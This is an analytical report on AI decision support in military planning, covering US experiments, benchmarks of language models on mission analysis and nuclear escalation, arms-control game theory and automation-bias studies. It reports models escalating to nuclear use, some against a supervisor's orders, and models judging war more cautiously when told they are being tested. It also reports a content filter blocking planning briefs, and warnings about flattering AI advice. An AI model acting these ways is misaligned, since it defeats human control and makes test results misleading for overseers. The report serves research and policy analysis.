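In May 2026 the Air Force combined the three tasks in an experiment called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, another chose the weapon, and a third built a course of action around that choice. Space Force personnel took part for the first time, and operators tested the software's logic while developers sat behind them and made changes. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now finish five or six. The team had also had a week of practice by then, and the quotation gives the number of taskings finished but no measured error rate.

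Errors can accumulate when tools are used in sequence, a risk that the earlier experiments could not reveal. If each of three tools is right nine times in ten and their errors are independent, only about 73% of the finished plans are free of error, unless a later tool or a person catches an earlier mistake.

In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the data were still being analyzed and that early trends showed the same acceleration as before. Another two-week DASH followed in July, with tools to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, according to a caption in Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (U.S. Air Force, 2026). The release describes harder scenarios, in which even the rules of engagement changed during play, and reports an Air Force scientist's conclusion that well-designed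 tools can free up operators' attention. It gives no viability or error rates, so the public figures on quality still come from 2025.

### How long does it take to check ten plans?

The general's figures for DASH-2 can show how the time saved changes when people check the output. This example assumes that checking one plan takes two minutes. That number is invented, and the accounts of DASH-2 don't report how long checking took.

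The staff take 16 minutes to write three plans and six minutes to check them. The software writes ten plans in eight seconds, but people then need 20 minutes to check them. The extra checking uses up most of the time saved on writing, so the headquarters gains less than two minutes overall, though it has ten plans to choose from instead of three.

Quicker checks would save more time. At 30 seconds per plan, the headquarters would save about 12 minutes, but an officer may not notice in 30 seconds that a plan uses an infrared weapon under a cloudy sky. Breaking Defense points out that subtle errors take more expertise to find than absurd ones.

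A headquarters could also check only the software's top three plans, which would take about six minutes. Nobody would then read the seven lowest-ranked plans, just as nobody looked at the launchers at the bottom of the list in the river crossing. Five officers could check all ten plans in four minutes, if the headquarters has five who are qualified. Or another program could screen out known errors, such as weapons unsuited to the weather, and leave people to look for the rest. That seems the most promising option, although the program would only catch mistakes that somebody has thought of.

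The problem grows with the number of plans. Checking the 6,000 solutions that one company's tool produced in an hour would take 200 hours at two minutes each, while checking one plan for each of the 20 problems would take 40 minutes. Software that writes thousands of plans is therefore useful only if it also discards nearly all of them, and people can't examine most of what it discards.

### Twenty people with Maven against two thousand without

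It is often claimed that the Maven Smart System can replace a large number of staff. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a case study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. With about 20 people in its targeting cell, the corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history.

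Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees are anonymous, and many had helped build the system. The team does not define "performance" or publish the measurements behind the comparison. The exercises ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets, while the 2003 cell was working in a war. The corps's commander judged the project by how efficient targeting became, so the claim is probably about speed and output, and is little evidence of how often either cell chose the wrong target.

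The figure of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, not the developers. At least 21 companies helped to develop the system, and when soldiers noticed that changing weather had made an algorithm less accurate, they needed developers to improve it. Still, this kind of saving is plausible. Without Maven, staff collect satellite images, pass requests up the chain of command and match munitions to targets largely by hand. Software can do much of that work without judging whether a building is a military target.

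Probasco also reports the army's hope that units will make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, where a decision means choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that load and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* repeated both the staffing comparison and the goal. US forces have since used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

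### What language models miss in mission analysis

The DASH tools worked on problems that someone had already defined. Staff define the problem during mission analysis, their first step in planning. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this. Most of the team works at Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI.

Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as orders, intelligence summaries and legal annexes. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures conflict. An AI model reads the packet and writes a brief of up to 3,000 words. The experts also wrote 1,257 requirements for what a sound brief should contain and which mistakes it should avoid, and a separate model grades each brief against them.

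The best of twenty models got 62% of the items right. Models included 58% of the items that a document stated outright, 49% of those that required combining several facts, and 33% of those they had to infer because no document stated them. They were good at carrying forward the limits on an operation and much worse at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding. Giving models more computation for reasoning did not consistently help.

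In one scenario, the commander's whole approach was to weaken Cuba's regime by having US forces protect civilians. Claude Opus 5's brief listed the regime's weaknesses and separately called for publishing evidence of killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime. It also used the phrase "willing regional partners" where the packet had named seven governments. An officer who read only the brief would not notice either omission.

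About six in ten of the failures were omissions. Each brief also contained three to five of the mistakes on the experts' list, such as presenting an unconfirmed report as fact, and about two of these were critical. Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, which a reviewer can check against their source. The reviewer has to know the packet well enough to notice what is missing, and that takes much of the work the software was meant to save.

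MA-Bench cannot show whether models do worse than people, because the researchers did not commission human briefs for comparison. Each would take a planning team a week or more. Real staff might also miss many of the 1,257 items, and the word limit lowers models' scores somewhat. The grading seems reasonably sound. Four military planners graded a sample of verdicts, and the AI grader agreed with their majority 78% of the time, although the planners often disagreed among themselves. A model that covers 62% of the items in minutes could be valuable to a planning staff, as long as they treat its brief as a partial draft.

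Some models also refused the work. A content filter cut off every brief that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for one scenario, and four out of five for another. A headquarters that relied on that model would have had to plan those operations without it.

### Do language models escalate more than experts?

A workable plan can still widen a war, so researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see how readily they resort to force. In a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, summarised by Stanford HAI, researchers tested five models in a simulated world, with one model playing all the countries in each run. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers.

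That experiment had no human players. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) recounts another wargame from 2024, which compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended strongly on how the scenario was framed. All these models are now obsolete. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 follow-up with twelve newer models. Some of them launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the problem.

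Payne, of King's College London, then ran 21 nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted their opponent's next move, announced what they would do, and then chose their actual move. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that at least one side used them in 95% of games, which is the higher figure that appeared in headlines. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when the simulation's random accidents escalated its already extreme choices.

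No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the time limit may not explain the whole difference.

A later test in War on the Rocks suggests that the rules of the game matter at least as much as the model. The models took ways out of the crisis until the testers told one side to settle a long-standing dispute on its own terms, and then nuclear use followed. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the escalation in such experiments to models learning from writing that is full of coercion and deterrence theory but short on de-escalation. Both explanations could be true. The first is the more practical worry for a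 headquarters, because the officer who writes the prompt can bias the advice without meaning to.

### The same question, asked five times

Advising on a single decision is closer to decision support than playing a whole war is. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests eight models, including GPT-5.2, on such decisions. About half of its 151 scenarios are crises in which the model must recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and asked every question five times.

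Each model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers about escalation, and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%. Payne's rates were far higher, partly because they covered whole games, which lasted nearly 16 turns on average. A player with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 15 turns would do so at least once in about 26% of games. That is still far below Payne's rates, so the presence of an opponent and the pressure to win probably account for much of the remaining difference.

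The models were also inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that the next answer might be a nuclear threat. Some of this inconsistency comes from the test settings, which allowed random variation in the answers and shuffled the order of the options. Different settings could make the answers more consistent, but not necessarily better. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

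On average, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may reflect the countries' real policies, since several answers for China cited its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first.

Neither Jensen and colleagues nor Payne have human answers to compare with these, so the claim that language models are more aggressive than experts still depends on the 2024 wargame. Nobody knows how often an expert would give the same answer five times.

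### Do models judge war differently when told they are being tested?

Even a good test result may be misleading if models behave differently during tests. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to play a leader deciding whether to start a war and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half the time, the prompt began with the extra sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values".

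That sentence cut average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 when it was included. This change came mostly from success and domestic support counting for less, since the weight on civilian deaths did not clearly rise on average.

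Chupilkin's result doesn't prove that models hide their real inclinations, because the sentence reveals what the examiner cares about as well as the fact that a test is taking place. An ordinary instruction to consider human values might have had a similar effect. Either way, a defence ministry may choose a model that passes an openly labelled safety test but gives more warlike advice in a headquarters, where the prompt contains no such sentence. Chupilkin recommends testing models with and without a statement of the test's purpose, and checking which facts change their answers as well as how cautious the answers are.

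## If one side bans AI in planning, will its adversaries use it anyway?

An armed force may still think it needs planning software that works fast but makes subtle mistakes if its enemy has it. According to the argument from competition, a state that adopts AI decision support gains an advantage over one that does not, and nobody can check whether a rival has kept a promise to abstain. A state that abstains should therefore expect to fall behind.

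### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth told US commanders that military AI would be a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems that do not reliably do what people intend. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes both remarks. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes him as wanting the US military to "build on its lead over our adversaries". It is harder for a state in the lead to claim that its rivals leave it no choice, though it may reasonably fear losing that lead.

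Some scholars reason the same way. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that acting at the speed of AI brings more advantage than slowly negotiating international norms. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) take a milder view in *China's Military AI Wish List*, a study of Chinese military purchasing. They think China's rapid prototyping should push US leaders to reform their own purchasing and adopt AI responsibly. They also favour talks with Beijing about these systems but consider binding commitments unlikely.

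Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, call a pledge that rivals cannot verify "cheap talk", because it burdens the state that makes it and gives nobody else a reason to act differently. But they reject the conclusion that oversight should be weakened. In their view, people who say that military success requires unconstrained AI targeting routinely offer no evidence, and democracies must avoid unlawful civilian deaths whatever an adversary does. They want strict human control of targeting software and would ban only systems whose attacks nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

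### A two-state example

Suppose states A and B each decide whether to adopt AI planning tools. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each state.

| | B abstains | B adopts |
|---|---|---|
| **A abstains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A adopts** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Two adversaries, A and B, each choose whether to adopt AI in planning or abstain. If B abstains, A gets 4 by adopting and 3 by abstaining. If B adopts, A gets 2 by adopting and 1 by abstaining. A does better by adopting in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both adopt and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had abstained. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

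The result depends on how much a lone adopter gains. Suppose accidents, such as a crisis set off when software misclassifies an exercise as an attack, cut its payoff from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same. A state that expects its rival to abstain now gets 3 by abstaining too and 2.5 by adopting, so mutual restraint is stable. Mutual adoption is also stable, because a state that gave up the tools alone would drop from 2 to 1.

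Which of the two outcomes occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. If A thinks B will abstain with probability p, abstaining is worth 3p + (1 − p) to A on average, and adopting is worth 2.5p + 2(1 − p). Abstaining is better only if p is above two-thirds. Even a state that would rather not use the tools will adopt them if it isn't confident enough that its rival will abstain.

Inspections can sustain restraint even if a lone adopter would gain a lot. Under the original payoff of 4, if the discovery of cheating leads both states to adopt, a state that adopts secretly gets 4 if undetected and 2 if caught. If the chance of detection is d, its average payoff is 4 − 2d. Abstaining would give it 3, so cheating is the better choice only if d is below one half.

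Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation. Küsters and Conradie make the same point in general terms, and add that false accusations matter as well as missed violations. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 20% of the time, and a false accusation also leads to mutual adoption, an honest state's average payoff is only 2.8. Inspectors would then have to catch more than 60% of cheats. All of this assumes that inspectors catch cheats in time. A state that expected to win a war before anyone found its software would worry little about mutual adoption afterwards.

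### When does a rival's adoption justify one's own?

In the original table, B's adoption gives A a reason to adopt only because A gets 2 by matching B and 1 by abstaining. Suppose instead that the tools' mistakes, such as unworkable plans and strikes on the wrong people, reduce the payoff of every state that uses them by 1.5. If B adopts, A now gets 0.5 by matching B and 1 by abstaining. A is worse off than if both had abstained, but copying B would leave it even worse off. B would also have done better to abstain, since it gets 2.5 as the lone adopter and would get 3 if neither adopted.

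A rival's adoption is therefore a reason to adopt only if the tools help more than they harm. That may vary by task, since software that sorts drone footage could help more than it harms even if software that writes whole plans does not.

A state can also respond to an enemy's AI without copying it. Probasco and colleagues recommend that the United States invest in deception, in ways to defeat Chinese sensors and in forces that can survive being found. If decoys and jamming raised the payoff for a state that abstained alone above 2, that state would no longer gain by adopting AI as its rival had. The scope of a ban matters too, because a force that gave up only AI-generated target lists would lose less than one that gave up all AI in planning.

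### What China has fielded, tested and asked for

Singer and Graham (2025), in *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle*, describe perhaps the clearest public case of Chinese troops using software that plans attacks. In an exercise, a system from the arms company Norinco sent out drones, modelled the battlefield from their data, tracked targets and devised strike plans for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. One exercise with a new product does not show that ordinary units have it. Norinco displayed nine other AI-enabled combat systems at the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, according to Defense One (2025), but an airshow display is mainly evidence of what a company hopes to sell.

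CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes an AI agent that researchers linked to the PLA's National University of Defence Technology said they had built into a command platform for battalions. They tested it in a simulated beach landing with five military experts. The command team reportedly acted 43% faster with the software, which recalled vital data with over 90% accuracy despite jamming. The headline overstates this result, since the reported gain was in how fast the team worked with the software, and the software was not shown to outperform commanders on its own. A simulation with five experts is also weak evidence of how the system would perform in a battalion at war.

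Purchasing records reveal much more about what the PLA wants. Probasco and colleagues examined over 9,000 public requests for AI-related goods and services from 2023 and 2024. These covered virtual reality and smart manufacturing as well as decision support, but excluded classified projects. One request was to help commanders plan responses to major events, and another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once. Most targeting requests concerned finding, identifying and tracking targets. Budgets were usually small and deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments more than mass deployment.

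The requests continued in January 2026, when the PLA sought servers for an "intelligent command information system" that could run two Chinese language models, Qwen and DeepSeek, according to a US congressional report described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). This too is evidence of an intention to buy.

There is fairly strong evidence that China would pursue these tools regardless of US policy. Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up its use of AI in 2017, and Probasco and colleagues find that the PLA hopes decision support will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps, which an American ban would not fix. But US conduct probably has some effect. In *PLA Watch #18*, Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) noticed more PLA commentary on military AI after the American operations in Iran, and think those operations heightened Chinese interest.

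### Chinese doubts about reliability and control

Many Chinese experts doubt that the technology is ready. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found that 59 discussed obstacles to developing or using it. These experts worried about poor data and weak testing, and many feared that untrustworthy systems could kill civilians, fire on friendly troops or escalate a war. They generally still expected AI to help China catch up with the United States, so their concerns were mostly reasons to improve the systems before relying on them.

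The PLA's official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, raised a similar worry in June 2026, warning that AI models that flatter their users could endorse a commander's errors and ignore the alternatives (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). Morris and colleagues describe another fear in PLA writing, the "Tacitus Trap", in which repeated errors or a lack of transparency destroy trust in AI-assisted decisions and weaken the commander's authority.

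Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, counted articles in an official newspaper stating that human commanders keep the final decision over AI-enabled operations. These rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025, while articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513. The count relies on keywords, and the newspaper prints only what the leadership permits. The count shows that the PLA has publicly committed itself to human command, but not what its officers believe or how they would act in a war.

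Other Chinese officers want to go further. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026) reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads a PLA engineering university, wants algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time.

The Chinese Communist Party has its own reason for caution, since only its Central Military Commission may mobilise the PLA. In 2024 Chinese researchers described an AI "commander" that they confined to a laboratory. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander* connects the project with the principle that "the Party commands the gun".

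Lim suspects that Xi may nevertheless be counting on AI to compensate for the generals he has purged. By January 2026, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022 were gone. Officers who have seen their superiors disappear may exaggerate how ready their units are, and planning software that relies on their reports would overestimate readiness too. Software that analyses sonar or satellite images would be affected much less. Lim infers this problem from officers' incentives and has not observed it in a working system. If the inference is right, China could gain less than the 4 in the example from being the only side to use AI planning.

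### What Russia uses

Russian forces have widely used software that speeds up attacks, but much of it may not depend on AI. In the Glaz/Groza system, a drone operator marks a target on the video, the software calculates the target's coordinates and the firing data, and an officer sends these to the guns. Drone teams and artillery units were using it routinely by August 2025. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that it cut the time from detection to impact from hours to a few minutes. A person finds the target, and the software's calculations are largely geometry and ballistics. A ban on AI decision support might therefore leave Russia, or anyone else, with much of this gain in speed.

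Russia's more ambitious systems are further from regular use. In August 2025 the defence minister announced Svod, which is meant to give units a shared picture of the battlefield, with field trials planned for that autumn. An earlier system with a similar purpose had unreliable data links and was vulnerable to jamming. Military writers also describe software that would forecast losses and the speed of an advance, then develop courses of action for a commander to choose from.

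Russian assessments rate image and audio processing at 6 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, but language processing at only 1 to 3. AI for higher-level planning remains experimental because such planning depends heavily on written orders and reports. Russian doctrine leaves the decision to commanders, and *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* finds that Russian military thinking keeps humans firmly in the loop in the near term.

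No public evidence shows that China or Russia relies on AI to write its operational plans, but both keep secrets, so this proves little. Küsters and Conradie name the United States, Israel and Ukraine as the front-runners in using AI in military operations, as far as public information goes, so from China's or Russia's point of view, the United States is the adversary that will use AI anyway.

### Can anyone check a ban?

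The nuclear arms treaties that Washington and Moscow signed between 1972 and 2010 limited objects that each side could count. Satellites photographed missile sites, and later treaties also let inspectors visit them. There is far less to count in software. Küsters and Conradie explain that two systems with identical chips and code can behave very differently depending on how developers trained them, and that the difference lies in billions of numbers that outsiders can hardly interpret.

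Treaty verification is also difficult because a model used for military planning can do harmless work too. In July 2026, six months after the request for command servers, the PLA sought DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. An inspector who found Qwen on a military computer would not know whether it was summarising X-rays or choosing targets. A PLA request from May required models to run on an internal network without internet access, so their developers could not see how the PLA used them.

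Such tools also do not always need a large data centre. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Researchers at a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks. Other researchers ran a target-recognition model on battlefield hardware during simulated naval operations. Outsiders learned of this work because the researchers published it, and a treaty would give them a reason to stop publishing. The purchase requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer available online.

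### Logs, inspections and visible uses

To enforce their ban on systems whose attacks nobody can reconstruct, Küsters and Conradie suggest starting with a requirement for logs that users cannot alter. In the river crossing, a log could show which footage led the software to flag the barn and how long the analyst looked at it. Diplomats would not have to agree on a definition of autonomy, which they have failed to do for years. But a log helps a foreign inspector only if the state hands it over, and few states would show an enemy how they find targets. A state could also keep a second system without logs. Parliaments and allies could use such records more easily than rivals could.

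Physical inspections work best on large projects. Outsiders can track imports of advanced chips and estimate a data centre's electricity use, which helps to limit the training of the most powerful models, but they would probably miss a small planning program on an ordinary server. Küsters and Conradie also discuss a standard layer of restrictions built into military AI, which an international body would audit as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. They acknowledge that a state could disable the restrictions once the auditors left.

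They make two less intrusive proposals. Developers could publish the results of tests in which examiners try to provoke dangerous behaviour, though a state could stage the tests. States could also report mistaken strikes that involved AI and investigate them together, much as the US and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 to notify each other of dangerous encounters. Governments dislike admitting such failures, but joint investigations would require less access than inspections. All these measures depend on states caring about their reputation and future dealings, which they might stop doing in a war.

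Another option is to ban uses that outsiders can see. A ban on exporting software that nominates people as targets would be easier to check than a ban on using it, because sellers have to advertise it and train their customers. It would not stop an army from building such software for itself. Observers can count an army's strikes and examine what they hit, but they can't tell from the damage whether an analyst or a program chose the target. For secret planning tools, the chance of detection could easily fall below the one half that the example requires.

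### Chemical weapons, blinding lasers and landmines

Some earlier bans worked without good verification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of poison gas in war, but it set up no inspections and let states keep their stocks. The main European enemies in the Second World War still did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Each side could retaliate, and masks limited what a gas attack would achieve. States did use gas when the victim had little ability to respond in kind, as Italy did against Ethiopia in the 1930s and Iraq did against Iran in the 1980s.

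The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is the closest precedent for a technology with civilian uses. It bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so industry can still use many of them, and it sends inspectors to civilian plants. States have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, but Syria kept using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. Investigators could identify Syria as responsible but could not stop it. A ban on AI in planning would be harder to verify, because inspectors would have no barrels to count or chemicals to sample.

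In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ban came before any army had fielded them widely, although Norinco already had one on the market. The ban does not provide for inspections, but it has largely held. Armed forces gave up little, because they could keep lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and temporarily dazzling an enemy.

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines shows that a ban can do some good without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 other states did, and they destroyed tens of millions of mines. The treaty later weakened because some members feared Russia, which it did not bind. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave.

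AI decision support lacks most of the features that helped these bans. Armed forces value it highly and already use it, most of the public isn't horrified by it, and inspectors would struggle to find it. A general ban would probably run into the same problem as the mine treaty did on Russia's border, and violations would be even harder to detect. A ban on AI advice about using nuclear weapons looks more like the laser ban, because states would give up little of military value. A ban on software that nominates people as targets falls in between. Campaigners could build public pressure around its victims, as they did with mines, but a target list, unlike a mine, leaves no physical evidence at the site.

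### Does competition also erode human oversight?

The argument from competition can also be used against human review. Careful review takes time, and nobody can check how carefully a rival's officers review targets. If one headquarters spends ten minutes on each target and its enemy spends two, the enemy can approve five times as many with the same staff. If the options in the table were "review carefully" instead of "abstain" and "approve quickly" instead of "adopt", with the same numbers, both states would choose to approve quickly.

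Some supporters of rapid adoption already reason this way. Hegseth, for example, is willing to accept imperfect alignment. Inkstick's *The Pentagon’s AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticises the memorandum for treating procedural safeguards as liabilities and measuring success by how fast the armed forces adopt AI. Annett would keep a human in the loop for decisions that risk escalation, but would move people to a position on the loop when the pace of fighting requires it. Annett also wants legal and ethical limits built into the systems, but people would still give up prior approval when there is most to review.

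A supporter of human review can answer that it benefits the side that does it. Bombing an empty barn wastes a bomb and leaves the real launcher free to fire, and killing civilians can drive away a state's allies. Küsters and Conradie argue that such benefits strongly offset the harm from delay. The PLA's public insistence on human command also suggests that a rival may keep people in charge for reasons of its own. If careful review helps a state whatever its enemy does, competition need not make the state abandon it. This argument is more convincing when staff have hours to choose between two crossing plans than when a launcher will leave in nine minutes.

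But anyone who gives this reply accepts that a rival's conduct doesn't settle what a state should do. If a state should keep careful review because it prevents serious mistakes, even when its enemy skips review, then it should also refuse a planning tool that causes more of these mistakes than it prevents, even when its enemy has one. Supporters of keeping humans in the loop therefore can't reject a ban on the grounds of competition alone.

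## Do people follow wrong AI advice when identifying targets?

Careful review protects people only if reviewers notice the software's errors. To measure how often they do, researchers ask people to identify a target, show them advice that is sometimes false, and record whether they change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, did this with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy's.

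Participants practised five times with feedback and no time limit. They then completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to look. After they gave a first answer, a supposed team member recommended an identification, and they could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

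People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with a modest background 25%, and those with the most 16%. They interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. On this reading, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and well-informed people rely on it about as much as they should.

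However, these rates count accepting a correct hint the same as accepting a false one, so they show who listens to AI most and only indirectly who listens too much. Another result does support the theory. Among people who did badly during practice, the share of AI-prompted changes that were improvements rose from about half for those with the least AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. But the sample included few real experts, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

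Most participants also did little better than guessing in practice, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when coin tosses would have produced 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested adviser, even if the advice turns out to be wrong. People who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

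People followed a human analyst more often than an AI when both were well tested, but they followed the AI more often when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suspect that people regard a half-trained algorithm as better than a half-trained person.

### How researchers measure reliance

To classify a change of answer, a researcher needs to know the first answer, the advice and the final answer. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme with four outcomes:

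| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

When a person's first answer matches the AI's advice, researchers cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Some studies, such as *Adjust for Trust* (2025), therefore exclude these rounds, but others count them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways to score the same behaviour. A person who starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it is over-reliant under one method and excluded under another. Over-reliance percentages from two experiments may therefore not be comparable.

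A low rate of following wrong advice is also not enough to show calibrated trust, because someone who ignores all advice has a rate of zero. People with calibrated trust correct a wrong answer after good advice more often than they abandon a right answer after bad advice.

### Random advice about whom to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference to AI advice than Horowitz and Kahn did. Participants directed a simulated armed drone over 12 places. At each one, they saw eight aerial photographs for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the participant answered again and then chose whether to fire a missile.

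The briefing included pictures of children and the damage from a drone strike, and participants said they took the task seriously. The robot told them it could make mistakes. It disagreed with them in half the rounds, regardless of whether they were right.

In the first experiment, 135 students reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their first answers were 72.1% accurate overall, but their accuracy after disagreement was 53.8%. In the second, 423 adults taking part online reversed 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. When deciding whether to fire a missile after the robot disagreed, participants acted against their own first identification in 61.9% of cases in the first experiment and 66.7% in the second. A plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box had almost as much influence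 as a talking humanoid, so the robot's humanlike manner explains little of the effect.

Participants were more likely to reverse a wrong first answer than a right one, and less likely to reverse if they had first seen civilians. They were also less likely to reverse when they were more confident. In the first experiment, those who kept their first answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who reversed it at 49.

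Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and suggest that participants could have concluded that the robot was faulty because it disagreed with them half the time. But the disagreements were weak evidence of a fault, since two independent observers who are each right 72% of the time would disagree in about 40% of rounds, or roughly five in 12. The robot disagreed in six, and nobody told the participants who had been right. The experiment shows that unsure people readily defer to a machine whose accuracy they cannot judge. An officer using a newly fielded target detector could be in much the same position.

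The results are weaker evidence of how often a trained officer would defer to an AI. The researchers did not specifically recruit soldiers, and they made the task hard enough to leave people unsure. They stress that this memory test does not resemble real target identification. The study also had no human adviser for comparison, so participants might have deferred just as often to a confident colleague.

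### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the aircraft test to future officers. In May 2025 they invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups had the same ten timed rounds and nine conditions. Eight of the conditions varied whether the adviser was human or AI, well tested or still in testing, and right or wrong. The ninth had no advice.

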